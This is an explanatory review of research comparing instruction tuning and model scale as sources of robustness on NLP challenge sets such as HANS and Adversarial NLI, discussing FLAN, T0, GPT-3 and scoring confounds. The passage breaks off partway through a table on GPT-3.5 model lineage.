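# Instruction tuning versus model scale as sources of robustness on NLP challenge sets

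## Base models, instruction tuning and challenge sets

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can improve a model in two broad ways. They can increase its scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and, in some studies, the amount of training text or computation. They can also train an existing model further on tasks phrased as instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Both usually raise scores on ordinary tests of natural language processing (NLP), but it is less clear which does more for robustness, meaning the ability to answer correctly when the easy cues in a test item point to the wrong answer. Researchers study robustness with specially built tests called challenge sets.

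### From base model to tuned model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, books, papers and code. A model trained only this way is a base model. In *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress that these models learn to produce likely text, which need not be correct. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong letter may be reproducing that pattern.

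Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining, and its usual first step is instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture to produce a model they named FLAN. For example, a translation dataset pairs the input "The dog runs." with the target "Le chien court." An instruction template changes the input to "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and leaves the target unchanged. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the target is now always a successful response to a request. Current pipelines add a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the request ends and the response begins, and they usually count only errors on the response.

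The wording of the instruction matters in itself. Wei and colleagues trained comparison models on the same tasks, one with no instructions and one with only a task and dataset name before each input. Both did substantially worse than the instruction-tuned model on held-out tasks (task types excluded from the tuning data).

Instruction tuning is often followed by preference training, which pushes the model towards responses that people rated higher, and by reinforcement learning. Most models released as "instruct" or "chat" have had several of these treatments. A base model and a tuned model made from it form a matched pair, and comparing them is the cleanest way to see what tuning did. With a released pair, though, the comparison measures the effect of all post-training, not just instruction tuning.

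In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that the developers of some recent base models, including Qwen and OLMo 1.7, put instruction data into pre-training. The researchers compared 56 base models and found that, at equal pre-training compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, the difference fell to about half a point on each benchmark. Comparing an old, small base model with a new, large one therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

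### What a challenge set separates

Much of the work on challenge sets uses natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Here is an item from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*:

Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

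Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so the rule "shared words mean entailment" wrongly predicts entailment. Such a rule is a heuristic that works on ordinary data but fails on items like this one. In MNLI, a standard NLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A model can therefore score well on the ordinary test without determining who paid whom.

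The HANS challenge set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the right answer for half of them. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best, did well on the MNLI test but labelled nearly all of HANS as entailment. They were therefore almost perfect on the half where the heuristic works. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, and BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object.

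Scores on the two halves have to be read together, because a model with a label bias towards "not entailed" (a preference for that answer whatever the input) would get full marks on the deceptive half and none on the other. A challenge set also rules out only the shortcuts that its builders thought of. A high score shows that the model does not depend on word overlap, but not that it understands the sentences.

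### Two things called robustness

HANS measures input robustness, which is a model's ability to stay accurate when the test item is deceptive or altered. Prompt robustness is the ability to give the same answer when the item stays fixed and only the wording or layout of the instruction changes (for example, from "Is the hypothesis entailed?" to "Does the first sentence imply the second?").

One common measure of this consistency is entropy, H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), where P(a) is the share of runs that give answer a. If four rewordings of a prompt all produce the same answer, the entropy is 0, and it rises to 1 if they split evenly between two answers. Entropy does not measure correctness, so a model that labels everything as entailment has perfect prompt robustness by this measure even though it fails every deceptive item in HANS.

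Instruction tuning on many tasks may make a model rely less on word overlap, but only when prompts are phrased like the tuning templates. The model would then do better on deceptive items under a familiar prompt and lose accuracy under an unfamiliar one, even though the items are no harder. Detecting this requires testing with more than one prompt.

### The ideal experiment

Separating the effects of model size and instruction tuning requires at least four models: two base models that differ only in size, and an instruction-tuned version of each, made with the same tuning data. All four are tested on the same challenge set. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

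| Invented accuracies (%) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | a = 52 | b = 49 |
| Large model | c = 61 | d = 74 |

The effect of tuning at fixed size is b − a for the small model and d − c for the large one, here −3 and +13 points. The effect of size at fixed tuning is c − a for base models and d − b for tuned ones, here +9 and +25. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of tuning changes with size:

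I = (d − c) − (b − a) = (d − b) − (c − a) = 16

With an interaction this large, the question of whether size or tuning contributes more has no single answer. The large tuned model scores 22 points higher than the small base model. Size alone adds 9 points, tuning alone subtracts 3, and combining them adds a further 16. Averaging would credit size with 17 points and tuning with 5, and hide that tuning harmed the small model. A study with only cells a and d could not divide the 22 points between size and tuning. The interaction is also the noisiest of these figures because it carries the sampling error of four accuracies. With 1,000 items per cell and accuracies near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points for one cell and, if the errors are independent, about 3.2 for the interaction.

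The effect of instruction tuning can grow or shrink with model size. When Wei and colleagues repeated their tuning at five sizes, it lowered accuracy on held-out tasks for models of 8 billion parameters and below, and raised it substantially at 68 and 137 billion. They suggest that learning the tuning tasks may use up a small model's capacity. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for the smaller model on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. The instruct version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 67.2% against 29.0% for its base, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 59.8% against 52.6%. The two studies used different tasks and tuning recipes, and neither result comes from a challenge set, but together they are reason enough not to assume that a tuning effect measured at one size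 holds at another.

Published comparisons tend to depart from the grid in three ways. The tuning data may include the test task, so results for FLAN and T0 on the challenge set Adversarial NLI depend on what their developers held out. The two models may not share a base model, as in any comparison of Google's PaLM with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on HANS. The prompts may also differ. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN natural instructions but gave its base model the prompts written for GPT-3, because the base model could not use instructions well.

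### How researchers read the answers

Even with four well-matched models, the researcher has to decide what counts as a model's answer. One method is to compare the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers and take the highest, without looking at generated text. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of this method in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models. Suppose the question is what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "iron", "basalt" and so on as continuations. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters.

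The cloze form needs a correction because longer answers have lower probabilities. One can divide ln P(answer | question) by the number of characters in the answer, or use ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")], which corrects for words that are rare in any context. Wei and colleagues also noted that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so that "no" appears more likely. They therefore listed the permitted answers in the prompt.

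The choice between multiple-choice and cloze forms changes the apparent effect of model size. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance on multiple choice but above chance on cloze, so multiple choice alone would miss some knowledge they had. The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 93.7% on multiple choice and 69.0% on cloze.

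Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found the same pattern for size and tuning together, across 95 models and ten datasets. They turned each answer option into a plain statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest likelihood. This accuracy rose slowly with size and hardly changed with tuning. When they prompted the same models to answer the questions, accuracy rose steeply with size, and tuned models did better. Ranking the options by likelihood also gave the steep pattern when the model was shown the question and choices, so the pattern depends on whether the model has to select from a list. The researchers interpret this to mean that tuning improves answer selection more than it changes the likelihoods the model assigns to statements. That is plausible, but they could not separate the effects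 of the different parts of post-training, and they used ordinary question sets rather than challenge sets.

The other main method is to let the model write an answer and extract the choice from the text. This suits tuned models, which often open with a phrase such as "Sure" before giving a letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored the same tuned models on MMLU both ways. Gemma-7b-Inst got 30.2% by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its text. A hypothetical base model that scored 40% by first token, the customary method for base models, would beat Gemma by about 10 points if Gemma were scored the same way, but lose by about 11 if Gemma were scored by its text. The models are the same in both comparisons, so at least one of these gaps is an artefact of scoring.

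The measured effect of model size also depends on how answers are scored. *My Answer is C* (2024), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat beats the 7-billion version on MMLU by 19.0 points when scored by the first token and 14.6 when scored by the written answer. The gains differ because the first token and the written answer disagree far more often in the smaller model. Scoring written answers has problems too, since the smallest of these models refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios. Scores also depend on the program that grades the text. Munjal and colleagues found that the instruct version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model on Math-500 with one grader and 0.8 points below with another.

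Measured prompt robustness also depends on how answers are scored. When Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the entropy of Gemma's answers was 0.87 when read from the first token and 0.56 when read from the generated text, where lower entropy means more consistent answers. In other cases, scoring by probabilities can make a model look steadier than it is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that a capable model can keep ranking the right candidate highest while the text it generates changes with the prompt.

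Researchers can also put worked examples (items with their answers) in the prompt. This helps address the objection that Chan and colleagues raise, since after a few correct answers the most likely continuation is another correct answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models on five NLI sets, including HANS. Without examples, the models did poorly on all but one of the sets, but a single example improved accuracy markedly. Researchers who compare base and tuned models without examples may therefore attribute to tuning an improvement that one example would have produced.

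Examples do not always favour the base model, however. Munjal and colleagues found that the instruct version of Llama 3 70B trailed its base on GSM8K by 32.67 points without examples and by about 4 with eight. Part of the larger gap may come from their use of different sampling methods for the two kinds of model. Examples can also bias a model's answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that when the sample answer in the prompt was "C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first token was C about 85% of the time on opinion questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only instructed it to start with a letter.

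The last choice is whether to use chat templates. Giving both models the same plain text keeps the prompt constant, but the tuned model then gets a different format from the one it was trained on. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that this could bias results against tuned models, and adds a follow-up in which 21 of them get their own templates. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), adding a chat template for Llama 3 raised accuracy from 14.62% to 67.53% on questions with no documents in the prompt, but lowered it from 67.93% to 35.15% with 14 documents. Changing the cap on answer length then brought the two conditions to 77.74% and 80.77%, so much of the reversal had little to do with the documents. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), the template changed the margins but not the main conclusion, since tuned Qwen2.5 models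 agreed better than their bases with a reference ordering at every size, with or without it.

Some benchmarks score each kind of model by the method that suits it. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, scores base models by log-probability and tuned ones by generated text. That is reasonable for ranking models of one kind, but comparing a base model with its tuned version this way mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the scoring method. Gu and colleagues run both the cloze and the multiple-choice form on every base model and keep the better score, which at least applies the same rule to all of them. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, records the generated text and the first-token probabilities from the same run. This separates models that rank the right letter first but write the answer in the wrong format from models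 that don't know the answer. For the grid, the safest course is to score all four cells by both methods, with and without worked examples, and to trust an effect of tuning or size only if it has the same sign under every setup.

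## FLAN and T0 on Adversarial NLI

In the autumn of 2021, two groups made the first comparisons of large base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a challenge set. Researchers at Google tested FLAN, and the BigScience collaboration tested T0, a smaller model. Both groups kept all NLI data out of their tuning sets and then tested the models on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a collection of items that people had written to fool the best NLI models of 2019. The results still matter, although the models are several generations old, because later tuning collections often contain NLI data, which makes the same experiment hard to run on released models.

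### How people wrote ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built *Adversarial NLI* by hiring crowdworkers to fool a trained NLI model. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After every attempt the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When an attempt fooled the model, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Only items that passed this check went into the development and test sets.

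One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it as entailment. As in HANS, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise.

The researchers ran three rounds, each against different models. Round 1 used BERT, trained on MNLI and on SNLI, an older NLI set based on image captions. Round 2 used a group of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, that had also trained on the items from round 1. Round 3 used RoBERTa models that had trained on the round 2 items as well, and its passages came from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides in addition to Wikipedia, the source for the earlier rounds. Verified model errors fell from 18.3% of the examples in round 1 to 8–9% in the later rounds.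 The three test sets contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, with the three labels in equal numbers, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

HANS isolates a few known heuristics, but an ANLI item can be hard for many reasons. When a linguist labelled 500 development items from each round, 58% on average needed outside facts or further reasoning, and 27% involved numbers or quantities. A wrong answer on ANLI may therefore come from missing knowledge or poor arithmetic rather than a shortcut.

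The other difference is that the items are adversarial only towards the models that the workers were trying to fool. BERT scores 0% on the round 1 test by construction, but RoBERTa with the same SNLI and MNLI training scores 47.6%. On rounds 2 and 3, where workers were trying to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa's score drops to 25.4% and 22.1%, below chance. No worker tried to fool GPT-3, FLAN or T0, so ANLI is a hard NLI test for them but wasn't built around their own shortcuts.

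Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa that was given only the hypothesis, without the passage. After training on ANLI and other NLI data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Because it could not compare the two texts, it must have relied on patterns in how workers phrased their hypotheses (contradictions may contain more negations, for example). A model can therefore score in the forties without the passage, at least if it has been trained on ANLI data.

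### GPT-3 near chance

ANLI was one of the few tests on which GPT-3 did badly at almost every size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested base models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All but the largest scored almost exactly at chance, even with worked examples in the prompt.

The largest model did little better on round 2, scoring 35.4% without examples and 34.0% with fifty. On round 3 it scored 34.5% without examples and 40.2% with fifty. Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 points for round 3 scores, so only the 40.2% is clearly above chance. Increasing parameters a hundredfold, from 125 million to 13 billion, brought no measurable gain, and the next increase brought about seven points on round 3 when the prompt contained examples.

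The failure extended to non-adversarial items. On RTE, an ordinary NLI set with two labels, only the largest model clearly beat guessing. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4% with examples, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. If so, these base models' ANLI scores partly reflected whether they could do NLI at all.

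### FLAN against its base

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, which Google pre-trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test one cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the others. For the NLI test they also removed the paraphrase cluster, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one entails the other. The remaining tuning data covered translation, sentiment analysis, question answering and other tasks, but none of the examples involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning took fewer than 2% as many training steps as pre-training.

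The table gives ANLI accuracy without worked examples, with the RoBERTa results for comparison.

| Accuracy on ANLI (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters (base) | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAN, 137 billion parameters (tuned, no NLI data) | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on ANLI, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on ANLI, passage and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

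Tuning added 8.1, 4.0 and 7.7 points on rounds 1, 2 and 3. With test sets of this size, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores is about two points, so the gains on rounds 1 and 3 are clear and the gain on round 2 is less certain. FLAN's scores are averages over eight instruction templates, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 or 1.4 points between templates. FLAN also beat the larger GPT-3 on rounds 2 and 3, whether or not GPT-3 was given examples.

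The absolute scores are modest. FLAN beat the hypothesis-only RoBERTa on round 3 but not on rounds 1 and 2. This comparison puts FLAN at a disadvantage, since it had no ANLI data during tuning and so could not have learned the workers' phrasing habits, but it still shows that much of the test remained unsolved.

Leaked test data probably does not explain the gain. Nearly all the items in rounds 1 and 2 overlapped with LaMDA-PT's pre-training text because their passages come from Wikipedia. But almost all the overlaps were in the passages, and having seen a passage does not reveal whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it. The base and tuned models also share their pre-training, so any benefit from the overlap should raise both scores.

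The mismatch in prompts is a more serious problem. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN natural instructions, but they gave its base model, LaMDA-PT, GPT-3's prompts, which end with "true, false, or neither?" They did not adapt these prompts to LaMDA-PT, so some of the measured gain could come from a prompt that did not suit the base model.

An experiment that removed the instructions from FLAN's tuning gives a rough idea of where its gain came from. Averaged over the three ANLI rounds and two small NLI sets, RTE and CB, FLAN scored 56.2%, and a model tuned on the same tasks without instructions scored 50.5%. The base model's average, calculated from its scores on the separate datasets, was 47.0%. About 3.5 points of FLAN's 9.2-point gain therefore came from training on many tasks, and the other 5.7 from phrasing them as instructions. Instructions mattered much more for answering factual questions,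 where leaving them out of the tuning lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 25.5%.

That NLI average should also be read with care, because CB has only 56 test items but counts as much as an ANLI round. FLAN gained 21.2 points on CB, more than on the three ANLI rounds combined. The variant tuned and tested with only the task and dataset name averaged 60.2% on NLI, higher than FLAN itself, largely because of its high CB score.

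### Does tuning hurt small models on ANLI?

Wei and colleagues came closest to the four-cell grid in their size experiment. They tuned LaMDA-PT models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, and held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and factual question answering together. They compared tuned and untuned models at each size, using the same tuning data throughout. The effect of tuning changed from negative to positive somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters.

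That result is an average across the held-out clusters, and only three of the 15 datasets in them are from ANLI, so it does not establish that tuning made small models worse on adversarial items. If the small LaMDA-PT models scored near chance on ANLI, as the small GPT-3 models did, they had little accuracy to lose there, and most of the decline must have come from other datasets. Although the experiment is good evidence that tuning and size interact, it is weak evidence about how they do so on a challenge set.

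*OPT-IML* (2022) provides more matched pairs at large sizes, comparing Meta's OPT base models at 30 and 175 billion parameters with instruction-tuned versions. It reports significant improvements at both sizes on four collections of instruction tasks, including FLAN's. This agrees with the upper half of FLAN's size experiment and adds a success at 30 billion, within the range where FLAN's effect changed sign. But the improvements are measured across whole collections of tasks, so they do not show how instruction tuning affected performance on deceptive items.

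### T0 and the same prompts for both models

T0 avoids FLAN's problem with mismatched prompts. Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, started from the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. Unlike GPT-3, T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output. It was pre-trained to fill in words removed from a text, which is unlike answering a prompt, so the researchers used a version that Google had trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction. This version, T5+LM, is the base model in their comparison.

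The T0 researchers held out from tuning every dataset for NLI and for three other task types: coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation. Volunteers wrote the prompts for the tuning and test datasets, and the researchers encouraged them to vary the style. One paraphrase-detection prompt is written as a request from a website administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. The researchers tested T0 and T5+LM on the same prompts and took the permitted answer with the highest log-probability as each model's prediction. They reported the median score over all the prompts for a dataset, without choosing the best one.

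T0 beat its base model, T5+LM, on all 11 held-out datasets, including ANLI. It also beat GPT-3 on every NLI dataset with about one sixteenth of the parameters, which T5+LM did not. For models of this period, tuning an 11-billion-parameter model therefore gave better results on ANLI than pre-training a base model sixteen times as large. But GPT-3's ANLI results had improved very little with size, so the comparison does not show that tuning helps as much as a sixteenfold increase in size on challenge sets generally.

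Using the same prompts for both models has its own bias, because base models handle natural instructions poorly and T5+LM might score higher in a format closer to its pre-training. FLAN's experiment instead gave the base model a GPT-style prompt. Tuning improved ANLI scores in both experiments, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Sanh and colleagues also tested whether one bad prompt could explain GPT-3's low scores. They ran a GPT-3 base model from OpenAI's public service on RTE with ten prompts. The prompt that matched the published one gave 58.8%, compared with the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of about 53%, and guessing gives 50%. The published GPT-3 scores probably come from a favourable prompt, so a bad prompt does not explain T0's lead over them.

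T0 scored below FLAN on ANLI, somewhere between GPT-3's mid-thirties and FLAN's mid-forties. T0++, a variant tuned on 55 datasets instead of T0's 39, matched FLAN with less than a tenth as many parameters as FLAN. None of the added datasets was an NLI dataset. A broader tuning mixture and a different base model made up for T0++ being much smaller than FLAN.

Instruction tuning helped T0 even at 3 billion parameters but hurt FLAN at 8 billion. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. T0's base model, T5, had been pre-trained to fill in missing words, which other work had found to be a more effective form of pre-training, and their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. In support of the second explanation, they noted that adding prompts improved T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN. No experiment changed one of these factors while holding the other fixed, so either explanation could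 be right. In either case, the failure at 8 billion parameters was specific to FLAN's recipe and does not set a general minimum size for useful instruction tuning.

### Why later FLAN models are a different case

The NLI scores of later FLAN models, such as FLAN-T5, do not continue the 2021 experiment, because the tuning data changed. The original 62 datasets include all three rounds of ANLI, which Wei and colleagues left out only when tuning the version of the model they tested on NLI. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a larger set of tuning data, Flan 2022, which merges the main earlier public collections. The paper counts NLI among its "held-in" tasks, meaning tasks included in the tuning data. Its held-out tests are MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Unless a developer documents that ANLI was removed, an ANLI score for a model tuned on this collection has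 to count as a held-in score.

Nie and colleagues report that adding ANLI and a fact-checking dataset to RoBERTa's ordinary NLI training raised its accuracy on ANLI's three rounds by 26.2, 23.5 and 22.3 points. FLAN gained between 4 and 8 points from tuning on unrelated tasks. Even BERT, after training on ANLI, scored 57.4% on round 1 and 48.3% on round 2, better than the 137-billion-parameter FLAN. A high ANLI score from a later FLAN model may therefore come more from NLI training data than from any general effect of learning to follow instructions.

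Training on NLI may teach a model to compare the premise and hypothesis more closely, but it may also teach the phrasing patterns that the hypothesis-only model exploited. Accuracy on ANLI alone cannot distinguish these effects. Tests on items from a different source, such as HANS, are more informative for these models.

### What size does for newer base models

Later tests contradicted the impression from GPT-3's results that size alone did almost nothing on ANLI. Madaan and colleagues tested base models on round 3, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, the larger models far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, and accuracy rose with each step in size. Most of the improvement from examples came with the first few, and accuracy levelled off at around ten. No model exceeded 70%, and ANLI was the hardest of the five sets.

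The three Llama models saw the same amount of training text, which makes this a cleaner comparison of size than any across model families. Size still helped after examples had made the task clear, so the larger models are not merely better at guessing what the question means. Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. Nearly every ANLI item shared at least one run of eight tokens with the pre-training text, but the researchers found no convincing sign that this raised scores.

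The amount of training text matters as well as the number of parameters. Madaan and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook the fine-tuned BERT model after about 500 billion. GPT-3's pre-training corpus held about 500 billion tokens in total. Too little training may partly explain why GPT-3 barely rose above chance, despite having two and a half times as many parameters as the larger Llama-style model.

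These newer base models are not directly comparable with FLAN's, because their pre-training data may include instructions and Madaan and colleagues used the multiple-choice form, which tends to favour stronger models. Still, FLAN's tuning added only 7.7 points on round 3, bringing its score to 47.0%, barely above the 46.1% of the best BERT model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI. The larger Llama models scored far higher than a fine-tuned BERT. This suggests that better and longer pre-training, combined with a few examples, eventually raised ANLI scores more than FLAN's tuning did.

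### Better reading or a clearer question

Instruction tuning can raise a model's ANLI score by helping it interpret deceptive items more accurately or by improving its grasp of the NLI task. For example, a base model that seldom chooses the "neither" label will get most neutral items wrong, however well it compares the texts. Learning to use that label may raise its score by several points without improving those comparisons.

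Results on ordinary NLI help separate these explanations, because ordinary items pose the same question without the adversarial selection. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN scored only 43.0% on SNLI, lower than on any round of ANLI. This is strange for a model that understood the task, since SNLI consists of short, simple sentences on which supervised models exceed 90%. With examples, FLAN's SNLI score rose to 62.3%, while its ANLI scores fell by between two and four points. The examples seem to have clarified what the labels meant, which helped on easy items but not on hard ones.

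Wei and colleagues also gave the base model examples, so readers can compare the effect of tuning on both kinds of item once both models have seen the task.

| Accuracy with worked examples (%) | LaMDA-PT (base) | FLAN (tuned) | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 54.7 | 62.3 | 7.6 |
| MNLI | 43.7 | 60.8 | 17.1 |
| ANLI round 1 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 5.2 |
| ANLI round 2 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 4.1 |

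Tuning still raised ANLI accuracy by four or five points under these conditions. The examples had not raised the base model's ANLI scores at all, so FLAN's advantage cannot come only from information that a few examples would supply. But tuning helped more on ordinary NLI, which widened the gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy. If tuning had mainly taught the model to resist misleading cues, that gap should have shrunk. Some ANLI items complicate this argument because they require outside knowledge or arithmetic, and better reading would not help much with them.

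Another experiment casts doubt on how much T0 used the wording of its instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, gave the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 between 32 and 512 labelled items from ANLI round 1, with prompts that either described the NLI task or were irrelevant to it. With 32 items, median accuracy was 36.4% for the proper instructions and 36.6% for the irrelevant ones; with 512 items, it was 51.4% and 50.8%. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of labelled items. This small model could learn the task from those items, so instructions may still help when there are none, but a gain on ANLI need not come from understanding the instructions.

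The evidence suggests that instruction tuning in 2021 made large models better at NLI in general, and that much of the improvement came from handling the task and its labels. Some of the gain on ANLI probably reflects better comparison of the two texts, since a gain of four or five points remained after both models had seen examples. Neither FLAN nor T0 gives good evidence that tuning made a model less dependent on a particular shortcut, because ANLI mixes too many kinds of difficulty. Testing for the word-overlap heuristic, for example, requires items like those in HANS.

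## PaLM and GPT-3.5 on the HANS test of word-overlap heuristics

HANS checks for three shortcuts, each narrower than the last. The broadest is the lexical overlap heuristic, which fails on the earlier example of the actor and the judge. The subsequence heuristic applies only when the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words, as "The actor danced" does in "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as the clause "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

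McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template. The three sets don't overlap, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap set is an unbroken run of words from its premise. Training on MNLI does little to discourage any of these heuristics. MNLI has 1,274 examples that support the subsequence heuristic and 72 that contradict it, and 1,004 that support the constituent heuristic and 58 that contradict it. Of the 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by detecting words like "not".

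Accuracy has to be split by label because an average can hide opposite kinds of error. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averages about 81%, with 72% on entailed items and 91% on non-entailed ones, so it mostly errs by rejecting hypotheses that follow from the premise. Text-davinci-003 averages about 84%, with 97% on entailed items and 70% on non-entailed ones, so it mostly errs by accepting hypotheses that don't follow.

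### Size and pre-training

The best evidence on size for small models comes from encoders, which output a label for a text instead of writing an answer. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The four smallest, from 4 to 42 million parameters, scored between 50% and 52% on HANS, even though their MNLI accuracy rose from 67% to 80%. HANS accuracy then jumped to 69% at 110 million parameters and 78% at 340 million. Size therefore helped only past a threshold, which the smaller models' gains on MNLI did not predict.

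HANS accuracy depended on model type and training as well as parameter count. RoBERTa with 125 million parameters matched the largest BERT, and ALBERT, which reuses parameters across layers, scored 69% with only 11 million. The 110-million-parameter BERT scored 54% with a standard training program and 69% with the researchers' own, a bigger difference than the one between that model and the next size up. Longer fine-tuning also improved HANS accuracy while barely changing MNLI accuracy for the larger models. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work by Tu and colleagues, who traced this benefit to the few HANS-like examples in MNLI, which models learn slowly.

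In 2022, Microsoft and Nvidia tested Megatron-Turing NLG, a much larger base model with 530 billion parameters. Without worked examples it scored 51.6% on HANS, slightly below the 54.8% of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With examples it reached 73.2%, while GPT-2 scored 49.8%. The two models differ in training data as well as size, but the developers also held size fixed by testing versions of Megatron-Turing saved at different points in pre-training. Versions trained on more text did better, and only the largest and best-trained models benefited from more than the first few examples.

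Some of this improvement came from correcting how the model answered. Two examples raised the combined probability of the permitted answers from 70% to 100% and partly corrected a strong preference for one label. When both examples had the same label, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73%. With more examples and a shifted cutoff between the labels, it reached 78.6%. The model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of item better than its ordinary accuracy suggested.

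After a correction for label bias, Megatron-Turing scored 97.5% on items that swap subject and object, where BERT had scored 0%. Megatron-Turing scored only 26.2% on items like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary". The prompts used examples from HANS itself, though never from the template under test, so the model had seen related items. Examples from MNLI make a harder test because they do not indicate that word overlap can mislead.

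### Which OpenAI models are base models

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten large models on HANS. Each prompt contained eight MNLI items with answers, followed by one HANS item phrased as "Is it definitely true that ...?" The sample had 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed items for each heuristic, 600 in all. Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, both with 540 billion parameters, allow a matched comparison, as do three models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series.

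The OpenAI names do not make clear which models are base models. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, reconstruct the lineage from documentation that OpenAI later took down:

| Model | Made from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | – | None (base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
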